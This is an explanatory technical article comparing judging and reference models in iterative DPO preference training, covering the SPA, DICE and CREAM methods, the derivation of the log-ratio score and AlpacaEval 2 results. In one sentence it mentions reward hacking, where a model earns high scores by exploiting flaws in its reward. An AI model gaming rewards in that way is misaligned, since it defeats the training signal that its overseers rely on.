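# Which model should judge a language model's own responses in iterative preference training

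## How a language model comes to label its own training pairs

Iterative preference training improves a language model in rounds. In each round, the model writes several responses to every prompt in a batch, a judge marks one response as better than another, and a training step makes the better response more probable and the worse one less probable. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round. Hiring people to judge new responses every round is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes: a separate scoring model, a language model prompted to judge the responses, or the model being trained, whose own probabilities imply a preference between any two responses. The choice of judge matters because training follows the labels even when they are wrong, so wrong labels also affect the responses the model writes in later rounds.

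### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. π(y|x) is the probability that model π gives response y to prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or fragments of words), each conditional on everything before it. Preference training normally begins after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good responses to a large set of instructions. The result is the supervised model, or SFT model, written π_init. It follows instructions but has not been trained on which of two passable answers people prefer.

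Preference pairs supply that information. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser). Pairs are the usual format because people find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues point out in *RLHF Workflow* (2024). To turn choices into something an algorithm can optimise, most methods borrow a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a hidden score r and lets the outcome of a comparison depend only on the difference:

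P(y_1 beats y_2) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability. The model places all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). Dong and colleagues concede that it may miss some of the complexity of human preference, but they use it because it has worked.

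The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs two stages after supervised fine-tuning. Developers first build an explicit reward model: they take a copy of the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit that number to the preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, with a penalty for moving away from π_init. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single stage can pursue the same objective. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

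L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The model in training is π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ. The loss discourages π_θ from moving away from a frozen model, the training reference π_ref, and the positive constant β sets how strongly. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is a log-ratio score, which is β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under one model and its probability under another. The expression is the Bradley-Terry formula with log-ratio scores in place of the hidden scores. Rafailov and colleagues derive this substitution from the objective of the two-stage recipe.

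Training usually starts with π_θ as a copy of π_ref, so both ratios equal 1, both scores equal 0, and the predicted preference is 50%. Each step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with more weight on pairs that the current scores put in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

At the common setting of β = 0.1, the predicted preference for y_w reaches 73% only once y_w has become about 22,000 times more probable relative to y_l than it was under the reference. Spread over a response of 200 tokens, that is a change of only about 5% per token. With a larger β, a smaller shift produces the same predicted preference, so the model stays closer to its reference.

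Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model as π_ref to match the preference datasets they had in mind, which consisted of responses from an SFT model. If the original SFT model was unavailable, they approximated it by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. When training runs over several rounds, the later responses no longer come from the SFT model, so the best choice of reference is less obvious.

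### One round, step by step

The original form of DPO trains a model on a fixed set of response pairs. These pairs cover only a small part of what the model could write, and the responses it tends to write change during training. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic experiment in which the new model's probabilities for responses came to exceed the starting model's by an average factor of more than e^25. The old pairs provide little information about responses that the starting model was so unlikely to write. Iterative training therefore collects new responses from the current model.

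*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called SPA in which the model labels its own pairs. Its π_init is Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning on the dialogue dataset UltraChat. The seed round runs DPO against π_init on 2,000 pairs with trusted labels, 3.3% of the preference dataset UltraFeedback, and produces π_0. The first self-labelled round follows.

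1. The researchers draw 8,000 new prompts, with no responses or labels attached.
2. π_0 writes two responses to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling for the two to differ.
3. π_0 also acts as the judge. For each response the program computes a log-ratio score, with π_0 in the numerator and π_init in the denominator, and records the higher-scoring response as y_w.
4. A copy of π_0 trains for one pass over the 8,000 pairs, with a slightly modified DPO loss and a frozen π_0 as the training reference.
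5. The trained copy becomes π_1.

In the next round, π_1 writes and labels responses to 20,000 more prompts, and training produces π_2. The last round uses 30,000 prompts. Of the roughly 60,000 pairs, 2,000 have outside labels, and successive versions of the model label the rest.

Other versions sample more responses per prompt and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this in their method, DICE, described in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Dong and colleagues do the same with scores from a separate reward model.

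In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested whether additional training rounds help more than additional data in a single round. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and a program labelled each response by comparing its final answer with the known one. Accuracy was 73.1% after one round, 74.8% after one round with twice as many pairs, and 78.0% after two rounds. Fresh responses from the improved model therefore helped more than extra responses from the old one, although the gains shrank quickly (81.1% after three rounds, 81.6% after four). Because the labels came from an answer key, the experiment doesn't show how well repeated rounds work with a judge that makes mistakes.

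### Four roles and one ambiguous term

In the SPA round above, π_0 had three roles and π_init had one. The literature is easier to read with the roles kept separate. The *writer* produces the responses. The *judge* decides which is better. The *judging reference* is the model in the denominator of the log-ratio score, and it exists only when the judge uses that score to label pairs. The *training reference* is the model in the denominator of the DPO loss.

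| Method | Writer | Judge | Judging reference | Training reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA (Kim and colleagues) | latest iterate | latest iterate | π_init | latest iterate |
| DICE (Chen and colleagues) | latest iterate | latest iterate | the iterate before it | latest iterate |
| RLHF Workflow (Dong and colleagues) | latest iterate | separate reward model | none | π_init |
| Iterative reasoning (Pang and colleagues) | latest iterate | answer key | none | latest iterate |

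SPA and DICE use the same training reference, and in the first self-labelled round their other entries in the table are the same too, because the iterate before π_0 is π_init. In the second round, to label π_1's responses, SPA still divides by the probabilities of π_init, while DICE divides by those of π_0. The SPA score therefore reflects everything that training has changed since supervised fine-tuning, including the effect of the trusted seed pairs, while the DICE score reflects only what the most recent round changed. Kim and colleagues found that changing only the judging reference in a round changes the win rate.

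The phrase "reference model" is therefore misleading on its own. SPA uses the previous iterate as the reference in its training loss, but not as the reference for labeling. In SPA and DICE, these two references must be different models. The previous iterate is already both the judge and the training reference. If it were also the judging reference, its probabilities would be divided by themselves, so every response would score exactly zero and there would be no labels.

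The roles can vary freely. Dong and colleagues, for example, keep π_init as the training reference in every round but start each round's training from the latest iterate. They report that this performs no worse than restarting from π_init and takes half the training time. Keeping π_init in the denominator makes the loss account for the model's total distance from its starting point. If the latest iterate replaces it, the loss accounts only for the distance moved in that round, so the model can move far from π_init through small changes over many rounds.

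### AlpacaEval 2 and its two win rates

To compare judges, researchers train one model per judge and see which model is better. Most of these comparisons use AlpacaEval 2, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). Its 805 prompts come from five instruction datasets, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025), a recent DPO study that uses the test. The tested model and a fixed opponent, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and it outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts. The opponent scores 50% against itself by construction.

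Long answers do well with this judge, and that is awkward for preference training, which tends to make answers longer. Dubois and colleagues showed the size of the problem by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo as the tested model: its raw win rate was 22.9% when they asked for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for detail. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

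P(tested model wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term captures the general difference in quality, the instruction term captures how hard each prompt is for the opponent, and the length term grows with the difference in length but levels off when the difference is large. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the fitted regression's predictions with the length term set to zero. It estimates how the model would have done with answers as long as the opponent's. In the same experiment, it ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

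Length-controlled win rates only partly correct for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that different length instructions moved the length-controlled win rate of a single Llama-3-8B model from 23% to 29%. The judge's set-up also matters. Dong and colleagues report 31.3% for their final model in their main results and 37.2% for the same model with the evaluator configured differently. They could also raise the figure to about 45%, but the model then did significantly worse on academic benchmarks. Close comparisons of win rates from different papers are therefore unreliable.

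The benchmark's rankings matched human votes closely at its release, but less closely in a more recent test. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, and found a rank correlation of 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one (1 would mean an identical order). In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) made the same comparison for 23 models, using an Arena ranking from April 2025 that adjusts for style, and found correlations of 0.761 raw and 0.746 length-controlled. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest length-controlled win rate of the 23, but human voters placed it ninth. Liu and colleagues suspect that stronger models are harder to rank.

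*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that automatic rankings become much less reliable when the models perform similarly. Two copies of one model that differ only in which judge labeled their training pairs may well perform this similarly. With GPT-4 Turbo as the only evaluator, a ten-point gap between them is still good evidence that it prefers one set of answers, but a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of anything, particularly if the answers also differ in length.

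### The candidate judges

Open-ended requests have no answer key, which leaves three kinds of judge. The first is the log-ratio score, which uses the probabilities of the judging model and, in SPA and DICE, those of a judging reference. It needs no outside model or written question. The second is a prompted judge, which reads the prompt and the responses and states or scores a preference in words. It may be the model in training, an earlier copy of it, or a stronger model from elsewhere. The third is an explicit reward model, which outputs only scores. Kim and colleagues compared SPA, which started from 2,000 comparisons, with PairRM, an external reward model trained on about 500,000. They argue that a prompted judge works only when the language model is already large and well aligned, and that an external reward model may fail on responses unlike those it was trained on.

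## The log-ratio score and what its reference model changes

The log-ratio score takes almost no extra compute once a model has been trained with DPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a measure of how far training has raised the response's probability relative to the reference model. The derivation that explains why such a rise should indicate quality also puts a condition on the reference model.

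### From the training objective to the score

For a single prompt x, the objective that DPO shares with the older two-stage recipe is to find the model π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

where E is the average over responses y that π itself writes. The average of the log ratio alone is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book on the models behind many image generators, a small β can make training unstable and encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward.

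The best π has an exact formula. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the expression in brackets equals −β log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]. The product π_ref exp(r/β) does not generally sum to 1 over all responses, but dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*. The best model is therefore the reference with extra weight on high-reward responses. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward:

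r(x, y) = β log (π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the log-ratio score. The second is a nuisance, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that even an estimate is expensive. Labelling a pair doesn't require it. Two responses to one prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

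r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) = β log (π*(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x)) − β log (π*(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x))

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference writes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 1. The weights π_ref exp(r/β) are then 0.80 and 0.54, Z is 1.34, and the best model writes the two responses with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40. The log-ratio scores are −0.30 and 0.70. Each is below the true reward by log Z, which is 0.30. This offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap between them is exactly 1, the same as the gap between the rewards. The best model still writes the worse response more often because the reference strongly favoured that response.

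Z(x) varies by prompt, so the score can rank responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts. A positive score also does not mean that a response is good. The score's average over the judge's own responses equals β times a KL divergence, so it is never negative, however bad the responses are.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio form can represent the preferences of any Bradley-Terry reward, whatever the reference. A suitable numerator therefore exists for each reference, but the theorem does not guarantee that a given trained model is that numerator. *From r to Q* (2024) adds that every language model is optimal for some reward function, though that function may not be well-behaved. The formula therefore always returns a number, even for two models whose difference has nothing to do with human preference.

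### Adding up the rounds

In the derivation, π_ref is the model from which distance is measured during training. The score therefore equals the reward fitted by a round of DPO only if it uses the same reference model that the judge was trained with. On a strict reading, the right denominator for π_1 is the previous iterate, which DICE uses. SPA instead divides by π_init, which did not appear in the loss that produced π_1.

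The SPA choice can still be justified, because log ratios add:

β log (π_1 / π_init) = β log (π_0 / π_init) + β log (π_1 / π_0)

Here π_0 appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The intermediate models cancel in the same way over any number of rounds. The score of π_t against π_init is therefore the seed round's score plus the scores of all self-labelled rounds up to t, while the score of π_t against π_{t−1} is only the last term of that sum.

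This identity follows from algebra and holds for any series of models, whether or not they are well trained. If each round also reached its optimum with the same β, the sum can be interpreted as a reward. If r_0 and r_1 are the rewards that the two rounds fitted, then π_0 is proportional to π_init exp(r_0/β), and π_1 is proportional to π_0 exp(r_1/β) and therefore to π_init exp((r_0 + r_1)/β). A single training run against π_init with the combined reward r_0 + r_1 would have produced the same π_1. The SPA score recovers the combined reward, and the DICE score recovers r_1.

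The two reference models differ only from the second self-labelled round on, so any difference between SPA and DICE in the first round must come from something else, such as the number of responses sampled or the adjustment for length. Chen and colleagues trained for two rounds, so the choice of reference affected only the second.

From the second round on, only the SPA score keeps the seed labels' contribution as a separate term. This is deduced from the sum, not measured. Keeping the term separate would serve Kim and colleagues' stated aim of spreading the human preferences in the seed data to new prompts. They also obtained higher win rates with π_init than with the previous iterate, which is consistent with the deduction but doesn't show that the separate term caused the improvement.

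Some of the seed labels' influence remains in the π_1/π_0 term even though the seed term drops out, because π_0 learned from those labels and then labelled the pairs that trained π_1. DICE also uses outside labels directly. Chen and colleagues mix outside-labelled pairs from the original preference dataset into each round's training data, because they expect a model that relies only on its own scores to forget what it learned in the first DPO stage. In their tests on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, an even mixture of old and self-labelled pairs worked best. The last round's change in DICE therefore includes new training on trusted labels, while SPA's does not, so a poor result for the previous iterate in SPA is weak evidence against DICE.

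Dropping old terms also has an advantage. If the model learned something false in the first self-labelled round, that error stays in every later score against π_init. With the previous iterate as the reference, the error's separate term disappears one round later, and the error persists only through the labels it has already influenced. Which reference is better depends on whether the model learned more truth than error in the earlier rounds, which can't be determined algebraically.

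*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the SFT model as both the judging reference and the training reference in every round. The score against π_init then meets the derivation's condition directly, without summing over rounds. The sum is still algebraically correct, but its terms no longer match the rewards fitted in each round, because every loss after the seed round measured distance from π_init rather than from the previous iterate.

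The reference can also come from before supervised fine-tuning. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) starts with no preference labels. It fine-tunes a model on about 3,400 human-annotated examples, then scores the model's responses using the version from before fine-tuning as the reference. This adds a term for supervised fine-tuning to the sum, and in the first round it is the only term. Similarly, in a run without seed labels, Kim and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the first judge and the base Mistral-7B as the judging reference. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 6.31% to 9.79%, and the length-controlled rate from 10.14% to 11.59%. The difference between an instruction-tuned model and its base therefore seems to carry some information about preference, although a gain of 1.45 points after length correction is small.

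### Two responses under three models

The reference can reverse a label even when the judge and the responses stay the same. Suppose that π_1 has written two responses, A and B, to a prompt in the second self-labelled round, and that the three models give them these invented log-probabilities (natural logs):

| Model | A | B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_init | −60 | −54 | −6 |
| π_0 | −54 | −53 | −1 |
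| π_1 | −53 | −50 | −3 |

A response's score, before multiplication by β, is its log-probability under π_1 minus its log-probability under the reference model. The last column of the next table uses the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 0.1 to give the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so a score difference of 3 gives σ(0.3), or 57%.

| Judging reference | Score of A | Score of B | Label | Probability of the preferred response |
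|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_init | 7 | 4 | A | 57% |
| π_0 | 1 | 3 | B | 55% |
| none (log-probability alone) | −53 | −50 | B | 57% |
| π_1 itself | 0 | 0 | tie | 50% |

The seed round raised A by 6 and B by 1, which gave A an advantage of 5. The first self-labelled round raised A by 1 and B by 3, which cut that advantage by 2. A judge with π_init as its reference counts both changes and prefers A by 3, while a judge with π_0 as its reference counts only the second and prefers B by 2. Ties aside, the two references disagree about a pair exactly when the last round shifted the advantage between the two responses in the opposite direction from all earlier rounds combined, and by less.

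One round earlier, π_0 would have been the judge, and either method would have favored A by 6 to 1, a 62% preference at β = 0.1. B gained more than A in the next round even though that round's judge would have labelled A the winner. This can happen because the round trained the model on other prompts, and the effects may carry over to this pair in unwanted ways.

The probabilities are all close to 50%, but the labels record only the winner, so a 57% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label. β multiplies both scores, so it doesn't affect the label for a single pair. Wang and colleagues therefore leave it out of their scoring formula, along with Z(x).

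Yang and colleagues tested whether wide margins are more reliable than narrow ones. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a Llama-3-8B model that had been through one round of DPO, and used the reward model PairRM in place of human annotators. For each prompt, they compared the pair with the widest margin and the pair with the narrowest. The log-ratio score agreed with PairRM on 63.1% of the widest-margin pairs and 55.0% of the narrowest-margin pairs. Wider margins were therefore somewhat more reliable, but the score and PairRM still disagreed on more than a third of the widest-margin pairs. Some of those disagreements may be due to errors by PairRM.

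The tie in the last row occurs in practice. To check its labels, CREAM ranks the same responses a second time with the preceding model as judge. In the first round, that model is also the reference, so every response would score zero. Wang and colleagues note this and use plain likelihood for that ranking instead. SPA's labelling rule gives an exact tie to y_2, so a judge measured against itself would always pick the second response sampled, which amounts to a random label.

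This also clears up an ambiguity in how Kim and colleagues describe their test of different references. They start from π_1, the model at the end of the first self-labelled round, and in one variant use "the current policy from the previous iteration" as the judging reference. The phrase could mean π_1 or π_0, but it almost certainly means π_0. Since π_1 is already the judge, using it as the reference too would give random labels, which are unlikely to have produced the clear gain in win rate that they report for this variant.

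### Judging without a reference

When Kim and colleagues remove the reference, they score a response only by its likelihood under the current model. A response's log-probability under π_1 is its log-probability under π_init plus the changes from each round, so removing the reference adds the log-probability under π_init to the score. In the example, π_init favoured B by 6 points and training moved the balance 3 points towards A, so B still won by 3.

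Those habits have little to do with preference. A response can be probable because its wording is common or because it is short, since each additional token multiplies the probability by at most 1. Using likelihood alone is mathematically the same as using a reference that gives both responses equal probability, which real language models rarely do. In the case with two possible responses, the log ratio recovered the true difference in reward exactly, while likelihood favoured the worse response by 60% to 40%, even though the model was perfectly trained. When Kim and colleagues compared references, they got the lowest win rates from likelihood alone.

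A model can give a response a high log-ratio score and still be very unlikely to write it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on pairs about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Each prompt described a network, the preferred response was a valid route and the rejected one was not. On new networks, the log-ratio score was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of pairs, but the same model could not produce one valid route for any network in the training or test data. Training had raised the probability of valid routes relative to the reference but left it too low for the model to write them. The researchers prove that, in general,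 the score can separate right from wrong answers by a margin δ without the total probability of right answers growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β), so a tiny initial probability can stay tiny.

"Reference-free" has another meaning in work on training losses. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model without a reference, and its reward is the average log-probability per token, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This average can rank responses differently from the likelihood of the whole response. If A in the example had 60 tokens and B had 50, A's average would be −0.88 and B's −1.00, so A would have the higher average despite its lower total. SimPO also requires the preferred response to lead by a set margin. *ξ-DPO* (2026) explains that just deleting the reference from the DPO loss leaves the preferred and rejected responses out of balance.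 A score without a reference suits a judge whose own training loss had none. The judge in SPA was trained with DPO, whose loss always has a reference, so training never fitted its likelihood alone to the labels.

### When the score differs from the true reward

The derivation treats the judge as the exact optimum for a reward that reflects what people want, but training never quite reaches that optimum. In self-labelled data, each pair usually appears with one fixed winner, so the DPO loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two scores becomes. The size of the scores therefore depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, and so does each round's weight in the sum. In SPA, the seed round makes three passes over 2,000 pairs and each later round makes one pass over its own, with 32 pairs per step. By the time π_2 labels the last set of prompts, the seed round accounts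 for about 190 of some 1,060 training steps. Steps don't all move a model equally far, but the trusted labels clearly have no fixed weight in a score against π_init.

Even a judge that fits its training pairs well can misjudge new ones. Razin and colleagues compared log-ratio scores with explicit reward models trained on the same data, starting from the same language models. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The log-ratio score depends more on the particular tokens, so raising one response's score may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. The judge may therefore prefer a response because its wording resembles that of the preferred responses in its training pairs.

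Wrong labels are a separate problem that better optimisation doesn't solve. DPO fits the reward that best explains its labels, so if the seed annotators favoured confident answers over correct ones, a well-trained judge will do the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the implicit reward depends on the quality and coverage of the preference data and may inherit its biases. Later rounds add labels that the model derived from its own scores, which bring in no new outside information about what people prefer. Those labels are only modestly accurate. Wang and colleagues put the ranking accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter-class judges at no more than 70%.

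Label errors also enter the next round through the training reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how this happens in methods that update this reference every round. If noisy labels have distorted π_t, the next round's loss measures distance from π_t's distorted probabilities. SPA and DICE both update the training reference in this way, so keeping π_init as the judging reference protects only the labelling step.

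If β changes between rounds, the score against π_init no longer matches the sum of the rounds' rewards, because each round's reward is its log ratio times its own β, while the score applies a single β to the sum of the log ratios. Suppose the seed round in the example used β = 0.01 and the next round β = 0.1. The seed round's reward favours A by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and the next round's reward favours B by 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. Together they favour B by 0.15, but the log ratio against π_init still favours A. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping β at 0.1 throughout. Chen and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1 separately for each method and model, and started from models that other developers had already trained with DPO, possibly with another β. DICE scores against the previous iterate, so each score uses only one round's log ratio, and a different β would rescale that ratio without changing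 which of two responses scores higher.

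## Supervised model, previous iterate or no reference: the measured difference

The algebra shows what each judging reference keeps in the score and what it drops, but measuring the effect on the finished model requires training runs. In Kim and colleagues' direct comparison on Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, the supervised model did best as the reference. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, though, and DICE improves its models while using the previous iterate as the reference.

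### Four judges for the same round

Kim and colleagues started from π_1, the model that SPA produces from 2,000 trusted pairs and one self-labelled round. They then ran the second self-labelled round once for each of four judges. The first judge divided π_1's probabilities by those of π_init, the second divided them by those of the previous iterate, π_0, and the third used them alone. The fourth was PairRM, the external reward model. To isolate the effect of the judge, they switched off self-refinement, the part of SPA's loss that weakens the training signal from doubtful labels. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent, with the gain over π_1 in brackets.

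| Judge in the second round | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| (starting model π_1) | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| π_1 divided by π_init | 15.08 (+4.51) | 19.56 (+7.67) |
| π_1 divided by π_0 | 13.73 (+3.16) | 17.66 (+5.77) |
| PairRM | 13.57 (+3.00) | 13.72 (+1.83) |
| π_1 alone, no reference | 12.83 (+2.26) | 12.35 (+0.46) |

All four judges improved the model, but part of that improvement might have come from another round of training, regardless of the labels. A run with random labels would have shown how much, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

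The previous iterate achieved about 70% of the supervised model's length-controlled gain and 75% of its raw gain. That is a lot for a score that excludes the seed round and reflects only the first self-labelled round, about 250 training steps on labels all chosen by π_0. Those labels still raised the raw win rate by almost six points, so the self-labelled round must have spread some of what the seed labels taught, or at least something that GPT-4 Turbo scores highly.

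### Length explains part of the raw gaps

GPT-4 Turbo favors longer answers, so a raw win rate above the length-controlled one usually means that a model's answers are longer than the opponent's. The models whose answer lengths Kim and colleagues report fit this pattern. The supervised model's answers averaged 901 characters, and its raw rate (4.72%) was below its length-controlled rate (7.58%). After two self-labelled rounds of SPA, the average was 2,749 characters, and the raw rate (19.94%) was above the length-controlled rate (16.23%).

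In the comparison of judges, the raw rate exceeds the length-controlled rate by 4.5 points with π_init as the reference and by 3.9 points with π_0. The two rates are about equal with PairRM, and the raw rate is half a point lower with no reference. Kim and colleagues don't report answer lengths for these four models, but the two log-ratio judges probably led to much longer answers than the other two.

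This is expected because likelihood alone favours short responses, while the log-ratio score tends to favour long ones. When Chen and colleagues used the log-ratio score without adjustment to judge responses from Zephyr, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

Using no reference scores 7.2 points below using π_init in raw win rate but only 2.3 points below after length correction, so length accounts for much of that gap. Length explains less of the gap between π_init and π_0, which is 1.90 points raw and 1.35 points corrected.

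### Comparing the gaps with chance variation

Kim and colleagues also repeated SPA with three random draws of 2,000 seed pairs, this time with self-refinement on and π_init as the judging reference throughout.

| Seed set | After the seed round (length-controlled / raw) | After two self-labelled rounds (length-controlled / raw) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.03 / 7.68 | 16.23 / 19.94 |
| 2 | 8.74 / 7.17 | 13.77 / 20.06 |
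| 3 | 9.54 / 7.59 | 16.38 / 19.74 |

The final length-controlled rates span 2.61 points, and the raw rates span 0.32. The length-controlled gaps between π_init and π_0 (1.35 points) and between π_init and no reference (2.25 points) are both smaller than the spread in length-controlled rates. The 1.90-point raw gap is about six times the spread in raw rates. The length-controlled rates differed by only 0.80 points after the seed round, so the self-labelled rounds either amplified small differences between the seed sets or added variation of their own.

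Kim and colleagues describe the variance as not significant and give 13.36% as the lower confidence limit for SPA's length-controlled rate. That figure equals the mean (15.46) minus the variance (2.10), which is not a confidence limit. The usual calculation gives a 95% interval from about 11.8% to 19.1%, which is wide because there were only three runs.

The spread between seed sets probably overstates the chance differences between the four judges, because all four started from the same π_1 and therefore from the same seed pairs. But Kim and colleagues report only one run per judge, and the judges might have ranked differently with another seed set. Their paper also contains two pairs of scores for SPA after its first self-labelled round: 10.57% length-controlled and 11.89% raw in the comparison of judges, and 11.88% and 12.95% in an analysis of answer length. The two models may differ in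 whether self-refinement was on, or they may come from separate runs. Their length-controlled scores differ by 1.31 points, almost as much as those of π_init and π_0.

The spread between seeds doesn't include error from the choice of test prompts, because every model answered the same 805 prompts. If each prompt were a simple win or loss, the standard error would be about 1.4 points for a win rate near 20% and about 1.9 points for the difference between two unrelated models. The real error of the difference is probably smaller, since models trained from the same π_1 tend to win on the same prompts, but a gap of 1.90 points on these prompts could still shrink on others. The 7.2-point raw gap between π_init and no reference is too large to explain this way. The results are therefore good evidence that a reference raises the raw win rate, but only weak evidence that π_init is a better reference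 than π_0.

The number of seed labels made a bigger difference than the choice between those two. Kim and colleagues ran two self-labelled rounds from seed sets of different sizes, always with π_init as the judging reference. The final length-controlled win rate was 10.36% with 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels, 12.36% with 1.7%, 16.23% with 3.3% and 18.52% with 10%. Larger seed sets also improve the starting model, but the gain over it grew as well, from 2.5 points with the smallest set to about 7 points with the two largest. More seed labels apparently made the model a better judge. If so, dropping the seed round from the score should lower the win rate more when the seed set is large.

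### DICE divides by the previous iterate and still improves

DICE starts from a much larger set of trusted labels than SPA does. Chen and colleagues used Zephyr and a version of Llama-3-8B trained with the same recipe, both of which had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs. In each round, the current model writes 16 responses to each prompt. DICE subtracts a penalty proportional to each response's length from its log-ratio score, then picks the best and worst responses. The researchers then mix in outside-labelled pairs, a step they call experience replay. These pairs make up half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama-3. The model trains on the mixture for 300 steps of 32 pairs.

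Chen and colleagues' main results cover two rounds, and an additional experiment covers a third. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates:

| Model and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, length-controlled | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Zephyr, raw | 10.71 | 17.67 | 20.16 | 15.30 |
| Llama-3, length-controlled | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama-3, raw | 15.50 | 25.77 | 30.99 | 26.18 |

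Over two rounds, the length-controlled rate rose by 8.02 points for Zephyr and 9.35 for Llama-3. The first round produced 79% of Zephyr's gain and 74% of Llama-3's, but the two references are the same model in that round, so those gains are not evidence for choosing one over the other. The second round added 1.68 points for Zephyr and 2.47 for Llama-3.

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problem-solving prompts, with the open model Mistral-Large as the evaluator. In the second round, Llama-3 rose from 33.52% to 39.13%, but Zephyr only from 18.15% to 18.45%. Labels based on the previous iterate therefore clearly helped Llama-3 in that round, but it is doubtful that they helped Zephyr.

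In the third round, both models lost nearly seven points on the length-controlled measure. The reference is a plausible cause, since by then the DICE score no longer included the original DPO training or the first self-labelled round. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3 also fell in the third round, from 21.80% to 16.86%, when Chen and colleagues replaced the log-ratio score with a prompted judge, which has no reference model. They suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed. SPA uses new prompts each round and keeps π_init as its judging reference. In its third round, the length-controlled rate fell from 16.23% to 15.39% while the raw rate rose from 19.94% to 21.13%.

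### Why the two methods' totals can't settle the question

SPA and DICE differ in much more than the judging reference. The SPA column below describes the main Mistral-7B experiment.

| | SPA | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted pairs before self-labelling | 2,000 | about 60,000 |
| Trusted pairs in later rounds | none | 10% or 50% of the training data |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | 16, with the best and worst forming the pair |
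| Control of length | cap of 300 tokens per response | penalty in the judge's score |
| Prompts | new in every round | the same set in every round |
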